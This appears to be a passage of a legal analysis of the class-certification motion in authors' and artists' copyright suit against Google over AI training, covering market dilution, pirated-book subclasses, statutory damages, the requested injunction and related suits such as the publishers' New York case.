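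Whether the law counts lost AI licence fees as harm is a common question, and Smith's evidence about whether a market exists would be largely the same for each type of work. The plaintiffs have therefore chosen the kind of harm that best suits a class action. But if Judge Lee follows Alsup and Chhabria, the plaintiffs will need to prove another kind of harm.

### Would market dilution help or hinder a class?

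The most promising alternative is market dilution, which Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of new ones at very little cost. The new books may reduce demand for books by human authors, even if they copy nothing from them. Judge Alsup rejected this idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

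Dilution suits a class action in some ways. A model trained on millions of books would be almost the same without any one of them, so no author could show that copying their book alone diluted the market. A court may also look beyond a single book. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), which the plaintiffs cite, the Supreme Court asked whether a use would harm the potential market if it became widespread. One study of how AI-written books affect sales could serve thousands of authors, few of whom could afford to commission it alone.

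But the harm would vary widely among authors. Chhabria thought AI-generated books could substantially reduce the market for typical romance or spy novels. He expected them to have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. The harm could therefore depend on an author's reputation as well as the type of book. A class of everyone whose book has an ISBN would include authors who had lost much of their income and others who had lost nothing.

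Chang sees questions about each owner's loss as an obstacle to AI copyright classes. The plaintiffs avoid those questions by seeking statutory damages, but dilution could raise some of them again in the fair use analysis.

Sag, by contrast, argues that individual rights are a "poor fit" for this collective harm, so courts should not count dilution against fair use. If he is right, the dilution argument fails for every member of the class, and a court would not need to study how dilution affects each genre.

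If courts do count dilution, the Books Class as the plaintiffs have defined it would probably be harder to certify. A dilution theory would better suit narrower groups, such as genre fiction writers or commercial illustrators, whose work competes with AI output in similar ways. The plaintiffs proposed subclasses based only on the source of the copies, and the public text of their motion does not develop a dilution theory. Going to trial without one would also be a serious risk. The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* lost for lack of market evidence, and although they lost only their own claims, a class that lost for the same reason would lose the claims of all its members.

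### Why the source of a copy matters

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how to treat pirated books. Alsup held that a company that copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". Chhabria thought this "begs the question", in passages Donoho quotes. Chhabria considered the download together with its ultimate purpose, and because he found Meta's training fair, he found its downloads for that training fair too.

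Their disagreement could divide the Books Class. If Judge Lee follows Alsup, members of the Pirated Books Subclass could win because of how Google obtained their books, even if the training was fair use. Much of the evidence would be common to the subclass, since it would concern how Google collected the files and what it did with them. In his order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup called a similar claim "classic litigation" for a class.

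The rest of the Books Class would get much less help from his ruling. If Google received a novel lawfully from its publisher, the author would have to show that the training itself was unfair or went beyond the publisher's permission. Both 2025 decisions favour Google on training. The artists are in a similar position, because the plaintiffs have not proposed a subclass for pirated images.

Judge Lee could also take a middle position. Sag would consider the source of the copies as part of market harm, not as a separate use. The Copyright Alliance wants the knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against fair use. Under the Alliance's approach, it would matter whether Google knew the books were pirated, and the same internal documents could probably prove that for every pirated book.

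The subclass still differs from the class that Alsup certified. Anthropic deliberately downloaded whole pirate libraries and kept them, including books it never used for training. If pirated pages reached Google only through a general web crawl, Google could argue that it never set out to build such a library. The plaintiffs' answer would be stronger if they could show that Google recognised the pirated books and kept them for other uses.

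The plaintiffs' definition of the subclass makes this harder because it leaves out pirated books that Google stored but never used, the books that would best fit Alsup's reasoning. Google can argue that it copied all the others for training, which is the argument Chhabria accepted. The plaintiffs could include the stored books by adding the word "downloaded" from their definition of the Books Class.

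## What money and what injunction do the plaintiffs want?

The plaintiffs want statutory damages for every work in their classes and an order that stops Google from training AI models on those works without a licence. The law sets the damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if Google infringed wilfully. The total could range from a few hundred million dollars to tens of billions, depending on how many works the classes contain and how much a jury awards per work. The plaintiffs have said much less about the injunction, which their lawyers described differently in writing and in court.

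### One award for each work

Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can, at any time before final judgment, choose statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The plaintiffs limited their classes to works registered early enough to qualify for these damages. In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side may insist that a jury set the amount.

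The section allows one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". A novel that Google copied for LaMDA, PaLM and Gemini therefore qualifies for only one award, however many times Google trained each model on it. This is so even though the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* calls every copy "a separate and distinct act of infringement". At most, a jury could set a higher award because of the repeated copying.

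Counting works can be harder when they are pictures, because all the parts of a compilation count as one work. The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has economic value of its own. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), it let a photography company recover separately for thousands of property photographs that the company had registered together. Sarah Andersen could argue that each comic in her collections has its own value because she also published her work online. The Twitter posts that Google uses against her registrations might then help her claim more awards.

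### What the total could be

The number of works in the proposed classes is not public. The plaintiffs blacked out their experts' partial count in the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*. They refer to "millions" of works but compare their class action with "tens of thousands" of individual suits. After the February 2026 hearing, Bloomberg Law referred to potentially thousands of authors and artists, and Courthouse News Service to potentially millions of claims. These numbers can differ partly because one person may own many works.

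The table assumes 500,000 works, slightly more than the final list in the Anthropic settlement.

| Award per work | Where the figure comes from | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Usual legal minimum | $375 million |
| $3,000 | About what Anthropic agreed to pay | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilfulness | $15 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $75 billion |

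The plaintiffs quoted quarterly revenue of $88.3 billion for Alphabet. At that rate, the company takes in $375 million in under ten hours and $75 billion in about eleven weeks. Each additional 100,000 works would add $75 million at the usual minimum and $15 billion at the maximum.

The complaint also asked for legal fees, costs and interest at the highest legal rate.

### Was the infringement wilful?

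In the Ninth Circuit, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum award but not the minimum, so a jury could find that Google acted wilfully and still award $750 per work.

The plaintiffs say in their motion that Google broke the law knowingly, "from the CEO on down". They say Google fell behind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "cut corners" and was confident it could afford the lawsuits. They black out most of the internal documents they cite for this.

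The plaintiffs relied on public evidence in their complaint. The copyright symbol appears many times in the C4 dataset, and some of the data came from known piracy sites. Three members of the Federal Trade Commission had also warned the AI industry in May 2023 that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law".

The copyright symbols are weak evidence of wilfulness, because Google could have known that its data contained copyrighted text and still believed that training on it was fair use. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable, good-faith belief of that kind rules out wilfulness. Two federal judges found AI training to be fair use in 2025, so it would be hard to call the belief unreasonable. If the plaintiffs can prove that Google knew some books came from pirate sites, the belief is harder to defend for those books.

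Google's witnesses have invoked legal privilege when asked why the company made a decision that the plaintiffs redacted. But if Google later argues that it acted in good faith because its lawyers thought training was legal, it will probably have to disclose their advice.

Wilfulness is well suited to a class action because the evidence concerns what Google knew rather than what each author did. But whether Google acted wilfully could still depend on where a book came from or when Google copied it. For example, a jury might find that Google acted wilfully in using pirated books in 2023 but not in using a publisher's files in 2020.

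### Can a jury set one figure for everyone?

The plaintiffs describe the damages calculation as a "straightforward" multiplication of the number of infringed works by the "statutory penalty". This description omits the difficult step of choosing the penalty. They argue that the choice depends on Google's conduct, including the circumstances of the infringement and the need to punish it, so a jury can decide once for the whole class.

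According to PayAuthors, Google argued in October 2026, when it opposed the textbook authors, that damages must be proved separately for each work. Juries may consider the revenue a copyright owner lost, and the owner of a bestselling novel may have lost far more than the owner of an out-of-print manual.

But juries have set uniform awards for large groups of works. After the Supreme Court sent *Feltner* back for a new trial, a jury awarded $72,000 for each of 440 television episodes, or $31.7 million. In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay Sony Music and other companies $99,830 for each of 10,017 musical works, or about $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out that award because it found Cox not liable on one of the two legal theories, not because the amount per work was uniform.

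These verdicts show that a single figure is practical, but the owners in both cases were companies that had chosen to sue, which most class members would not have done. Members who expected a larger award could leave the class and sue alone.

Judge Lee could also ask the jury for a separate figure for each group of works. Suppose 50,000 of the 500,000 works were pirated books, and the jury awarded $5,000 for each of those and $750 for each of the rest. Google would owe $250 million for the pirated books and $337.5 million for the others, or $587.5 million in total. This would be much easier to administer than 500,000 separate awards, and the plaintiffs' proposed subclasses already divide the books by source.

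Asking for $750 for every work would avoid most, but perhaps not all, of the dispute over differences between works. A court can reduce an award to $200 per work if the defendant proves it had no reason to think it was infringing. That argument generally fails if the copy the defendant used carried a copyright notice. Almost every printed book has a notice, but many pictures online don't, so Google might try to raise this defence image by image.

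### Constitutional limits on the total

Awards that are lawful for each work can add up to an unconstitutional total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 unlawful automated calls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, the company owed about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that due process can limit such a total in extreme cases, even when Congress set the amount for each violation, and told the trial judge to consider whether this was such a case.

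A court applying *Wakefield* asks whether the total is "wholly disproportioned" to the offence and obviously unreasonable. It considers the award to each person, the overall sum, how long the violations continued and how blameworthy the defendant was. Google could argue that Congress chose $750 with ordinary lawsuits in mind, not ones over a dataset of millions of works. The plaintiffs could answer that the total is large only because Google copied so much.

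The argument is much stronger against the higher figures. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for a three-year AI licence, more than three times the statutory minimum of $750, so the minimum hardly looks oppressive for a similar book. An award of $150,000 would be 60 times the licence fee. The argument belongs after a verdict anyway, since the Ninth Circuit does not let judges refuse to certify a class merely because the damages might be enormous.

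### Actual losses and Google's profits

The plaintiffs could instead seek, under section 504(b), what the owners lost plus any of Google's profits that came from the infringement and are not already counted in those losses. They alleged in their complaint that they lost the licence fees Google never paid, and that their work fell in value because Google's copying had depressed the market.

To claim Google's profits, the plaintiffs would first have to prove the revenue connected with the infringement. Google would then have to prove its costs and show how much of the profit came from other sources, such as its engineers' work. The plaintiffs listed 17 products that they say use the models, including Search, Gmail and Maps. Most of these made money long before Gemini existed, so the plaintiffs would need evidence of how much revenue the models added.

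They would also have to divide the profit among the works. LaMDA's training data contained 1.56 trillion words, so a 100,000-word novel would make up about one part in 15.6 million. If Google had made $1 billion from the model and a court divided the money by word count, the novel's share would be about $64. The plaintiffs would call this far too low, because they say a model learns grammar, knowledge and complex reasoning from books. But there is no obvious formula for measuring a single book's contribution, which helps explain why they prefer statutory damages.

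The plaintiffs cite *Napster* to argue that Judge Lee can certify a class before its members choose between the two kinds of damages. They also rely on *Leyva v. Medline* (2013), in which the Ninth Circuit held that differences in damages alone cannot defeat class certification. But that same year, the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* that plaintiffs must offer a way to measure damages across the class that matches their theory of the harm. These plaintiffs could meet that standard fairly easily for statutory damages, but their public motion contains no formula for actual losses or profits.

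Chang accepts that statutory damages may seem to avoid this problem but considers them unfair, because the registration rules exclude creators who produce many works or have little money. Those creators could claim only their actual losses, which are the hardest to prove for a whole class.

### What the injunction would cover

In their motion, the plaintiffs ask for an order barring Google from training generative AI models on "Class Works", or copying the works for that purpose, without a "proper license". At the hearing, according to Courthouse News Service, they said Google should be transparent when it tries to use copyrighted work and ask for the owner's consent first. Consent is roughly the same as a licence, but they do not request transparency, which would require Google to tell owners what it was doing, in the public text of the motion.

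The order would be narrower than the plaintiffs' broader statements suggest because it covers only "Class Works", which are works that Google has already used and that meet the registration limits. It would not cover a novel published next year or an old drawing that the artist never registered. It would also let Google keep selling a model it had already trained, unless running the model counted as copying or using the works.

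The phrase "proper license" is also a problem because federal rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and the two sides disagree about whether Google's terms of service already allow training. Judge Lee would have to settle that question or define the kind of licence she meant.

The plaintiffs have also asked a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, which section 503(b) of the Copyright Act allows. In their December 2024 complaint, they sought the "destruction or other reasonable disposition of all copies" that Google and Alphabet had unlawfully made or used, but did not specifically mention models or datasets. A dataset containing whole books clearly includes copies. However, a court could order a model's destruction only if it accepted the plaintiffs' allegation that the works are embedded in the model's parameters, or treated the model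 as equipment for making copies.

The request for destruction does not appear in the public text of the certification motion. Posts at Chat GPT Is Eating the World show that the plaintiffs amended their complaint after December 2024, so the request may have changed. Judge Lee could also order Google to delete the files but let it keep the models. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded but not the models it had trained.

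### When a judge can certify an injunction class

For an injunction class, the plaintiffs need a single order that would help every member. Their proposed wording fits fairly well because Google would have to follow the same rule for each work. They could strengthen their case by asking Judge Lee to declare that Google's standard terms do not cover AI training, since Rule 23(b)(2) also allows class-wide declarations.

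The plaintiffs cannot use the injunction class to collect statutory damages. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, about 1.5 million women sought back pay and an order against discrimination. The Supreme Court held that claims for individual sums of money belong in a damages class, where members receive notice and can opt out. The plaintiffs suing Google avoid this problem by requesting a separate class for each remedy. If Judge Lee certified only the injunction class, the eight named plaintiffs could still seek money for themselves, but not for the rest of the class.

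Two recent cases against Google show that courts decide these requests separately and may refuse the injunction class. In *Calhoun v. Google*, Chrome users said Google had collected personal information despite promising not to unless they turned on a feature called sync. Google argued that newer documents had replaced the promise. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused an injunction class in June 2025 because she found no ongoing injury to the whole group, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can't Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reported that the users had not identified a promise Google was still making.

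Google could similarly argue that GLaM, LaMDA and PaLM are past models and that it has since changed how it collects data. The plaintiffs say the harm is "ongoing" but redact the sentence that explains why. They have a better argument than the Chrome users had, because Google keeps training new versions of Gemini, and a copyright owner can object to copying even if Google never promised not to copy. They still need evidence that Google continues to use the class's works.

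*Calhoun* also suggests that the plaintiffs' other requests could fail. In that case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused a damages class because users' knowledge and consent varied, and she refused a class limited to particular issues because it would not have moved the case forward.

In *Rabin v. Google*, customers sued Google for ending a free set of office tools that they said it had promised to keep free. The judge certified a damages class of commercial users but not an injunction class, according to the *Order Certifying Class and Appointing Class Representative and Class Counsel*. The damages class excluded non-commercial users who could have opted to keep the free service, because their claims depended on why they had not done so.

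Google might try to use that part of *Rabin* against website owners who never used its controls on AI training. The comparison is weak because copyright owners do not normally have to opt out of being copied. The controls matter more to Google's argument that some owners gave permission by leaving their pages open.

### When a judge can grant the injunction

Certifying an injunction class would not entitle the plaintiffs to an injunction. They would first have to win the case and then satisfy the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose rule the Ninth Circuit also applies to copyright. They would have to show four things:

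- They have suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money and other ordinary remedies are not enough to compensate for it.
- The balance of hardships between them and Google favours an order.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

A court cannot assume irreparable harm just because someone infringed a copyright. Google won on this point in *Perfect 10 v. Google* (2011). The Ninth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction to Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, because the company had not shown that Google's services caused the harm it feared.

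The plaintiffs' case on damages makes the first two parts harder to prove. They say Google harmed a functioning market for AI licences, which suggests their loss can be measured in money. They can reply that damages for past copying won't prevent copying for the next model, and that authors should not have to sue again after each release. In *eBay*, the Supreme Court also refused to treat a willingness to sell licences as an automatic bar to an injunction.

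The last two parts would depend heavily on how broad the order was. A ban on using a fixed list of books in future training would cost Google much less than withdrawing Gemini. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in *eBay* that the owner of a small component can use an injunction to demand too much money for it. Google could make the same argument about a single novel in a huge dataset. Nguyen and Porter, by contrast, see bargaining power as a benefit of class actions, because creators can only negotiate with companies worth billions as a group.

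### What Google would have to change

The plaintiffs want Google to ask permission before it trains on their work, whereas Google's existing controls mostly require website owners to object. Since September 2023, site owners have been able to add an instruction called Google-Extended to robots.txt, a file that sets out how automated programs may use a site. According to Google's documentation, this keeps the site's pages out of the training of future Gemini models without affecting the site's place in search results.

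Google-Extended would not be enough to comply with the order. It works for whole websites and has no effect on models that Google has already trained. Only a site's operator can use it, so an author cannot exclude a copy of a book on a pirate site. It also does not cover all of Google's AI training. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in May 2025 in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search that the search division could still train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out.

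The setting does not apply to files from publishers or work uploaded to Google's services. YouTube added a separate control in December 2024, but it covers training by outside companies, not by Google.

To obey the order, Google would need a list of the class works and a copy of each one to compare with its data. Before training a new model, it would have to search the datasets, remove any unlicensed matches and repeat this whenever it added data. The court would also have to decide how much copying counted, since the data might include a review that quotes a paragraph of a novel, or a smaller or cropped version of a photograph.

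The plaintiffs say in their motion that Google could have excluded copyrighted works from its training data. If Google answered that it cannot reliably find those works, it would have a stronger argument that the order is too burdensome.

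## Who else is suing Google over AI training, and how do those suits affect this one?

Publishers, a photography company and a group of writers that includes the journalist John Carreyrou have also sued Google over AI. Seven textbook authors want to join the California case, and an Alphabet shareholder has sued Alphabet's leaders. The publishers' suit matters most to Judge Lee's decision because it proposes a class in New York that overlaps with the one before her. Google cites that suit as proof that copyright owners can sue without the California class, although the publishers also want to sue as a class.

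### The publishers ask to join

On 15 January 2026, the textbook publisher Cengage and Hachette, which publishes novels and general non-fiction, asked Judge Lee to let them represent publishers in the case. Albanese (2026), in *Publishers Move to Join Copyright Lawsuit Over Google's Gemini AI Product*, reported that their trade body, the Association of American Publishers, announced the request. The association said they acted because the authors and artists were trying to certify a class that included publishers, and Google had objected that such a class would be too complicated. The publishers thought they could help sort out the complications.

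Cengage and Hachette's *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026) argued more specifically that authors and publishers would have to divide the single award for each work, and that no publisher was in the case to argue for a share. The two companies also said their large catalogues gave them a distinct view of how AI affects the market. Both had agreements with Google about Google Books. Jessica Stitt, who manages Cengage's anti-piracy work, declared that Cengage had agreed only to specific limited uses and had never authorised AI training.

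They took *Bartz* as their model. In that case, the authors suing Anthropic first proposed classes that left out publishers. At the certification hearing, Judge Alsup asked what would happen if an author had assigned every right to the publisher, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recounted in a later order. He then asked both sides about a class of everyone who owned the right to reproduce a book.

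Google's *Opposition to Publishers' Motion to Intervene* (2026) accused the two publishers of trying to "hijack" the case. Google had subpoenaed Hachette in March 2025 because it published some of Steve Almond's books, and the publishers' own lawyers had mentioned the lawsuit in briefs as early as January 2024. The publishers answered that they could not tell whether the class would protect them until the certification briefs set out who would belong to it. Google had the stronger argument, because every version of the class since 2023 had included publishers, even though other details changed.

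Google also said the publishers would add claims over Gemini's output and over books Google had downloaded but never used for training. The publishers replied that they mentioned output only as evidence of market harm. For the downloaded books, Google cited Judge van Keulen's ruling that works "acquired by Google but not used to train the models" are outside the case, and said the plaintiffs had not challenged it. That ruling is a problem for the plaintiffs' proposed Books Class, which covers works Google "downloaded and/or ingested". Judge Lee may have to remove "downloaded" from the definition or explain why it can stay.

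Cengage and Hachette say the authors' lawyers recognised in a court filing that intervention would benefit the class. But at the February hearing Joseph Saveri, one of those lawyers, had to insist that the authors were adequate representatives, because saying otherwise would have undermined his own request for class certification.

Judge Lee was sceptical of the publishers at that hearing. In its July filing, Google (2026) quoted her as "a little bit troubled" that they had left so many points and details out of their first papers. When their lawyer conceded that the case probably wasn't "the lane for publishers" if she refused to certify a class, she said that sounded like "hedging your bets".

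### The New York suit

She had still not ruled on the request when the two publishers sued Google in New York on 10 July. The scientific publisher Elsevier, the novelist Scott Turow and S.C.R.I.B.E., the company that owns the copyrights in his books, joined them as plaintiffs.

Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes three Google services that received complete works for limited purposes:

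- Google Books received books so that people could search them and see short extracts. The plaintiffs say the 2015 ruling in Google's favour made its copying lawful for that purpose only.
- Play Books received digital files so that Google could sell authorised e-books.
- Google Scholar received full copies of millions of journal articles for a search engine that directs readers to places where they can lawfully read them.

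The plaintiffs allege that Google copied works from these programmes to train early versions of Gemini, and they quote internal documents in support. In one, Google's staff called the use of publishers' Play Books files "highly problematic for Google" and mentioned possible fines of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Another listed "restrictive licenses" for some partners' books and a greater risk to Google's fair use defence. The plaintiffs also quote Gemini's lead engineer as saying, "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess."

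These quotations are the best public evidence against Google's licence defence, because they suggest that its own staff doubted whether the publishers' agreements allowed training. But they are short extracts chosen by the other side, and an employee who warns of a legal risk has not admitted that the company broke the law. Google told the New York judge that the complaint uses information about Google Books from the California case. If the quotations came from there, the authors and artists have the documents too, and the blacked-out passages of their certification motion may draw on some of them.

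The two proposed classes compare as follows.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Named plaintiffs | Eight authors and artists | Three publishers, Turow and his company |
| Works | Books with an ISBN, and two-dimensional images | Books with an ISBN, and journal articles with a standard identifier |
| Models | GLaM, LaMDA, PaLM, ULM/PaLM 2, Imagen and Gemini | LaMDA, PaLM, Bard and Gemini, with all their versions and "relatives" |
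| Copying | Downloading or ingesting works to develop the models | Copying from Google's services, downloading web scrapes, or training |
| Registration | Within five years of publication and before training, or within three months of publication | Within five years of publication and before copying, or within three months of publication |
| Other claims | None | Removal of copyright information |

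The New York plaintiffs make a separate claim for each kind of copying, so they could win on the files Google took from Play Books even if a court found the training itself to be fair use. Their fourth claim is that Google stripped authors' names and copyright notices from the works while preparing its data. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets statutory damages for that at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

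They also offer much more evidence of competition from Gemini than the California plaintiffs do in the public text of their motion. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say that Gemini, when asked for a section of N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, produced a nearly word-for-word copy. It also wrote a sequel of almost 23,000 words to Turow's *Presumed Innocent*. The plaintiffs say it can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents. The publishers have evidently learned from *Kadrey*, where the plaintiffs lacked such evidence. But the examples show what Gemini can write on request, and the plaintiffs will still need to show that such books reduced their sales.

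The New York class definition covers works that Google copied "without such owner's authorization". Judge Lee struck the first California definition as fail-safe partly because it used similar words. Google could raise the same objection to the New York class, and would have a good chance of success if the case came before Judge Lee.

### "3,000 miles away"

After filing in New York, Cengage and Hachette asked to withdraw from the California case. Google (2026) called their original request a "strategic ploy" to take control of any certified class and claim a share of the lawyers' fees. It wanted the publishers and their lawyers to pay what it had spent opposing them. It also pointed out that Judge Alsup had criticised the same lawyers for insinuating themselves into the Anthropic case and then asking for fees, although he had never appointed them to represent the class.

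Judge Lee let Cengage and Hachette withdraw their motion in August and denied Google attorneys' fees. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion* (2026), she was concerned that the publishers had filed their new case "3,000 miles away". She called this a tactic that would "surely duplicate efforts" and waste the courts' and parties' time and money.

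Google had by then asked Judge Preska for permission to seek a transfer to California under the first-filed rule, by which the court that received the earlier of two overlapping cases normally hears both. Google's *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026) argues that both suits concern the training of the same models and that the New York plaintiffs belong to the proposed California class. It adds that Almond's claims over some of the same works are already before Judge Lee, who has supervised more than eighteen months of evidence-gathering. Google also says its agreements with the publishers require them to sue in California.

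The publishers answered that New York is the historic centre of American publishing, that its courts had handled the Google Books case, and that Google employs people there who work on AI. In their complaint, they put Google's Manhattan workforce at about 14,000. Google replied that three of the five plaintiffs are based elsewhere and that the relevant engineers and evidence are in California. It also pointed out that in January the publishers had themselves told Judge Lee that a substantial part of the events took place in her district.

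Judge Preska heard the argument on 8 October and reserved her decision. No ruling had been reported by 5 December. Recent cases favour Google. PayAuthors reported in October that two suits against Meta by publishers and authors had just moved from New York to California. Its *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) reports that on 22 October the judge declared one of them, a class action by Elsevier, Cengage and Hachette, related to *Kadrey*. Judge Preska does not have to follow those decisions, but it would be a little surprising if she kept this case.

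Where the publishers' case is heard could affect the result. In New York, they could rely on *Texaco*, the Second Circuit decision that counted lost licence fees as market harm. If the case moves, Ninth Circuit law will apply, and they will have to overcome the contrary views of Judges Alsup and Chhabria. A transfer would not merge the two suits. Judge Lee could run them side by side or pause the publishers' case until she had decided on the authors' class.

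### The textbook authors

On 28 September, Michael Sullivan, Kenneth Saladin, Zvi Bodie, Alan Marcus, Kevin Patton, Dana Loewy and a company called Lion Den asked to enter the California case. They want to file their own complaint and lead a subclass of textbook authors.

Both sides answered on 19 October, in docket entries 504 and 505. PayAuthors reports that the lead lawyers for the authors and artists would accept a separate complaint, related to the existing case, but oppose any change in who leads it. They say the request came too late and that the textbook authors have not shown a conflict with the rest of the class. Google opposes the entire request, calling it "too little, too late". Judge Lee is due to hear it on 6 January 2027.

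The textbook authors have a reasonable case for separate treatment, although they asked for it very late. The Anthropic settlement excluded educational works from its default split between authors and publishers. If a settlement paid $3,000 for each book, a novelist who split it evenly with the publisher would receive $1,500, while a textbook author whose contract gave them 15 per cent of such payments would receive $450. Someone negotiating for both groups could easily agree to terms that suited novelists better.

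Google uses the textbook authors' points against the whole class, but Judge Lee could certify the class and appoint a separate lawyer for the textbook authors when the parties start discussing how to divide the money.

### Carreyrou, EVOX and the shareholder suit

John Carreyrou, who wrote *Bad Blood*, and five other authors sued several AI companies in a single case and chose not to propose a class. Google objected that plaintiffs cannot join companies in one case merely because each infringed the same copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Urges Court to Remove It From Authors' AI Copyright Suit* (2026). A federal judge in California agreed, and the writers must now bring separate suits against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity AI, Nvidia and xAI, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

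EVOX Productions photographs cars and licenses the pictures. Google asked Judge Lee to treat EVOX's new suit as related to the authors' and artists' case, and she agreed over EVOX's opposition, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Relating two cases puts them before the same judge without merging them, so EVOX keeps its own claims and lawyers. By the blog's count, the publishers' suit was then the only one against Google not before Judge Lee.

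Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed *Rosen v. Pichai* in San Jose on 11 November 2026 against thirteen of the company's directors and executives, including Sundar Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, explains that Rosen is suing on Alphabet's behalf, so any money he recovered would go to the company. Rosen says its leaders built the AI business on pirated and copied material while telling investors it was "responsible AI". He also says that because investors did not know about the legal risk, Alphabet overpaid for the $169.6 billion of its own shares it bought back between April 2023 and November 2025.

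Authors and artists would receive nothing from Rosen's suit, and it does not directly affect whether Judge Lee should certify a class. The class action affects Rosen's suit more than his suit affects it. A certified class would increase Google's possible liability and make the risk Rosen describes look more serious, while a ruling that training is fair use would remove much of his case.

### Where authors and publishers disagree

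The Association of American Publishers says publishers are "united with authors" in the litigation. Turow's decision to sue alongside Hachette supports that, as do declarations from Cengage and Hachette that six authors, including Mankiw, consented to the publishers' claims over their books.

Publishers and authors have conflicting interests over money. In New York, Hachette and Turow both list his novel *Innocent* among the works they say Google infringed, but the law allows only one award for it, so whatever Hachette receives reduces Turow's share. The two can probably agree on a split, but thousands of other authors would depend on whoever negotiated for the class.

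Control over future licences may matter more in the long run. Hachette Book Group and its fellow plaintiffs say that publishers guard authors' rights and normally hold the exclusive right to reproduce a book and to authorise others to do so. But an author may think an old contract never gave the publisher the right to sell AI licences. If a court ordered Google to obtain a "proper license", the author and publisher could disagree about who may grant it and whether the author can refuse.

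The licence defence also affects authors and publishers differently. A novelist could lose a claim because of an agreement between the publisher and Google that the novelist had never seen. A publisher in the case could explain such agreements, but it would also have a reason to defend having signed them.

Google says the named plaintiffs hid publishers' interest in the case. Court rules required each side to list anyone with an interest, and the plaintiffs certified that they had nobody to list, although Hachette had published some of Almond's books. The omission does not show that Almond would represent publishers badly, but it gives Judge Lee a reason to ask how Almond would protect them.

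The judge could address the conflict by certifying separate subclasses of authors and publishers, each with its own lawyers. The authors' class would then need a new publisher representative, and the two obvious candidates have left. Excluding publishers altogether would raise the problem Judge Alsup saw in *Bartz*, because some authors have assigned all their rights to publishers and may have no claim on their own.

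### Do the other suits make a class unnecessary?

To decide whether a class action is superior to separate suits, Judge Lee must consider how much class members want to control their own cases, what suits they have already begun, and whether concentrating the claims in one court is desirable. Google (2026) relies on *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace* (1996), in which the Ninth Circuit overturned class certification for users of an epilepsy drug, partly because nobody had shown that a class action was superior.

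Carreyrou's case helps Google most, since it shows that some authors prefer to sue without a class. EVOX's case may show the same for a company with a commercial picture collection. The other examples are much weaker, because the publishers have proposed a class of their own and the textbook authors want to lead part of the existing one.

Google's success against Carreyrou also weakens its argument to Judge Lee that authors can sue alone, because Google persuaded another judge that they cannot sue several AI companies together. That ruling may well be correct under the rules on joining defendants, but in practice it means that six writers with one set of complaints need six lawsuits, which few authors could afford.

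The Anthropic settlement is better evidence of what most owners want, since very few left that class. The guaranteed payment gave them a reason to stay, so more people might leave a class that still had to win a trial. But nothing in the settlement suggests that many authors are eager to sue on their own.

In New York, Google also warned Judge Preska of "a real risk of duplicate work and inconsistent judgments" if two courts heard overlapping claims. Class actions are meant to prevent that kind of harm. Google can fairly say that it was objecting to two competing classes, but thousands of separate suits about the same training would repeat the work far more often, and each judge could reach a different answer on fair use.

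Google's best reply is that Judge Lee can reduce the duplication without certifying a class. She has already related EVOX's case to this one, and she could let the plaintiffs in related cases share documents and testimony about how Google trained its models. That would make suing cheaper for companies and well-known authors who have already hired lawyers, but it would do little for an author whose claim is too small to attract a lawyer.

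## What follows if the class is certified or refused?

If Judge Lee certifies a damages class, Google will have to defend against the whole class in one case, and owners who would rather sue alone will have to opt out. If she refuses, the eight named plaintiffs can continue with their own claims. Other owners will have a limited time to bring their own suits and may be too late to start another class action over the older copying. She had not ruled by 5 December 2026. Once she does, Rule 23 lets her change the ruling until final judgment.

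### The possible rulings

Judge Lee can grant some of the requests in the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* and refuse others.

| Ruling | What it would give members | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| All classes certified | A joint claim for damages and an injunction | Disputes over particular owners and licences |
| Only some certified, such as the Pirated Books Subclass | The same, for owners of those works | Individual suits by everyone else |
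| Injunction class alone | A possible order on future training | Each owner's claim for money |
| Issues class | A binding answer to particular questions | Each owner's remaining questions and award |
| Refusal with leave to try again | Nothing yet | A second motion |
| Refusal without leave | Nothing | Individual suits and a possible appeal |

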